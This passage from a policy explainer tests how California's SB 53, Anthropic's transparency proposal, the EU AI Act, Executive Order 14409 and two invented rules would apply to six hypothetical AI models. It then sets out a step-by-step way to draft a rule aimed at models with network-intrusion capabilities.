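3. A foreign company publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and people download it in many countries, including in the EU.
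4. A small company sells American employers a hiring tool trained with 10^20 operations. Nobody uses the tool or its results outside the United States.
5. A large developer uses a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations for its own research and has never released it.
6. A company of 30 people trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations that is very good at breaking into networks, and offers it through an API.

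Two of the six rules in the table are also invented. The foreign-access rule requires a licence before any foreign person, at home or abroad, uses a closed model. It resembles the Commerce Department's 12 June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but applies to every closed model. The public-service rule requires a safety assessment before anyone offers an AI service to the general public, whatever the model's size. It doesn't apply to internal use or to products sold only to businesses.

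We assume that each model is the largest its developer has trained, and that the American companies operate in California. "Unstated" means the answer depends on a fact not given in the case, and is followed by a question about that fact. "Secret" means the answer depends on a criterion the government hasn't published.

| Case | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Foreign-access licence | Public-service rule |
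|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large firm, sold worldwide | Yes, upper tier | Yes | Yes, with safety evaluation | Secret | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Start-up with high spending | Lower tier only | Yes | Unstated: offered in the EU? | Secret | Unstated: any foreign users? | Unstated: sold to the public? |
| 3. Foreign open-weight model | No | No | Light duties, unless designated | No, according to press reports | No | Unstated: does anyone run a public service on it? |
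| 4. American hiring tool | No | No | No | No | Unstated: any foreign users? | No |
| 5. Unreleased large model | Yes, upper tier | Unstated: much riskier than its public models? | Unstated: used in the EU? The law is also unclear | Secret | Unstated: any foreign staff? | No |
| 6. Small model with cyber skills | No | No | Unstated: offered in the EU? Evaluation only if designated | Secret | Unstated: any foreign users? | Unstated: can anyone sign up? |

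Case 3 is closer to the threshold for systemic risk than it appears in the table. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

The model in case 5 took a third more compute to train than the one in case 1, but its developer has fewer duties. California requires confidential summaries of any internal-use assessments, but no transparency report on the model. Anthropic's proposal would require the developer to cover the model in its twice-yearly risk report only if the model was substantially riskier than those the developer offers outsiders.

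### Why the start-up gets different answers

In case 2, the model is large enough to be covered by both SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal, but only the proposal would apply the full set of duties to the start-up. The company's revenue is a tenth of SB 53's $500 million threshold, so it stays in the law's lower tier, while its spending meets the proposal's test.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That draft would have put the start-up under the heavier duties. The later addition of "and over $500 million in revenue" exempted the start-up from them.

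The "or" in Anthropic's proposal also makes the result less sensitive to the exact revenue figure. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed covering companies with $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 it had raised the revenue figure to $500 million. The start-up's spending qualifies it under both versions, but a company with $300 million in AI revenue and $600 million in spending would have been covered in 2025 and exempt in 2026.

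Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with US state governments, told WIRED that he found it hard to imagine a start-up meeting the threshold. WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Case 2 describes such a start-up. Covering it makes sense because having few customers so far doesn't reduce the model's risks.

### Why most of the rules miss the hiring tool

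None of the six rules would require anyone to check whether the tool in case 4 rejects qualified applicants because of their age or race. The foreign-access rule might apply if, say, one of the employer's recruiters was an Indian citizen on a work visa. The supplier would then need a licence for her to use the tool, though not for her American colleagues, and the licensing decision would not show whether the tool was biased.

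The public-service rule misses the tool because employers are the customers. Applicants live with the results, but nobody offers them the service.

Lowering California's compute threshold wouldn't bring the tool under the law. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of a million to reach 10^20 operations, and even then the tool would be exempt because, like Rite Aid's face matcher, it isn't a general-purpose model.

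A better remedy is a separate trigger based on use, such as "any system that helps decide who gets a job", with its own duty to test for discrimination. The law would then cover very large models *or* hiring systems, but each group would face tests suited to its own risks. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, with separate parts of the law for models, which are components, and systems, which are setups that people can use for some purpose.

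Such a law needs definitions that cover every part where a term is used. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" but defines that term only for systems. Developers have to work out what it means for a model.

### Why the hacking model is hardest

Case 6 is the most dangerous of the small models, but it falls below every size threshold. Its training used 1/200 of the compute in SB 53's threshold and 1/20 of that in Anthropic's. Anthropic's framework says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, but it doesn't propose one.

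A bigger company that trained the same model could face different duties. If the large firm in case 1 offered the hacking model through its API, Anthropic's proposal would require the firm's risk report to take account of it, because the report must cover every model the developer serves to outsiders. The model is equally dangerous in either case, and the small company probably has fewer people to watch for misuse.

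Executive Order 14409 has the most suitable trigger because it is based on what a model can do to a network. But taking part is voluntary, and a company of 30 people has no way to learn the threshold, as Hickok points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). It is also unclear whether this model would meet the reported "state of the art" requirement, since it leads in hacking but perhaps in nothing else.

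The NSA may want to see such a model. In August 2026 a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part in its review, so outsiders can't tell whether it is reaching small developers.

The European Commission could designate the model if the company offered it in the EU, but only if it counts as general-purpose. A model that writes both essays and attack code would probably qualify, but one that only scans networks might not.

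### Drafting a rule in order

A drafter who starts with a training compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, may later find that it has little to do with the harm that worried the legislature. Starting with the harm avoids this, as long as the harm is specific enough to show which models matter. One example is people using AI models to break into hospitals and power companies. "AI risk" is too broad because it covers hiring tools, hacking models and much else.

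The next choice is whether to regulate the model, the company or the use. Here it should be the model, because an attacker would gain the model's capabilities. Regulating the company would be better if the worry were that developers hide their safety failures, and regulating the use would be better if the worry were discrimination.

It makes sense to choose the trigger only after that. The drafter might require a screening test for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and for any model that its developer has trained or advertised to find or exploit software flaws. A model that scored above a published level would need a full evaluation. The compute threshold covers models that could have picked up hacking skills their developers didn't intend, and the purpose criterion covers small models built for hacking.

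The starting event depends on when the harm can begin, and that may be during testing, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed. The drafter could require secure containment from the first hacking test, and require the evaluation to be finished before any outsider gets access. A model the developer never plans to release would need the evaluation before staff could connect it to outside networks.

The drafter can then try the rule on the six cases. The rule covers cases 1, 2 and 5 by compute, and case 6 if the company built or advertised the model for hacking. It rightly leaves out case 4, because biased hiring is a different harm that needs its own law. It misses case 3, which may matter if the foreign model turns out to be good at hacking. A power to designate the model would help only if the foreign company cooperated. Otherwise the government would have to download the weights and test them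 itself.

This check should include the burden on harmless models. If 300 small security tools meet the test of purpose and each screening costs $50,000, the bill is $15 million a year, much of it for products that help defenders. The drafter could use a cheaper automated test or exempt tools that can detect flaws but not exploit them.

The rule also needs a way to change. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets useful criteria for the state's yearly review of its definitions: whether a developer can tell before training or deployment whether the law will apply, whether the answer is simple to work out, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A test of hacking skill does badly on the first criterion, since nobody can score a model before it exists. But the developer knows what it is building the model for, which is another reason to include the test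 of purpose.

Officials should be able to lower a threshold as well as raise it, within limits set by the legislature, and to replace the measure itself. A deadline can ensure that they update the definition. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, set its initial definition of a covered model to expire on 1 January 2027. A drafter who copies this idea should keep the old definition in force until a new one is ready, or a missed deadline would leave the law covering nobody.
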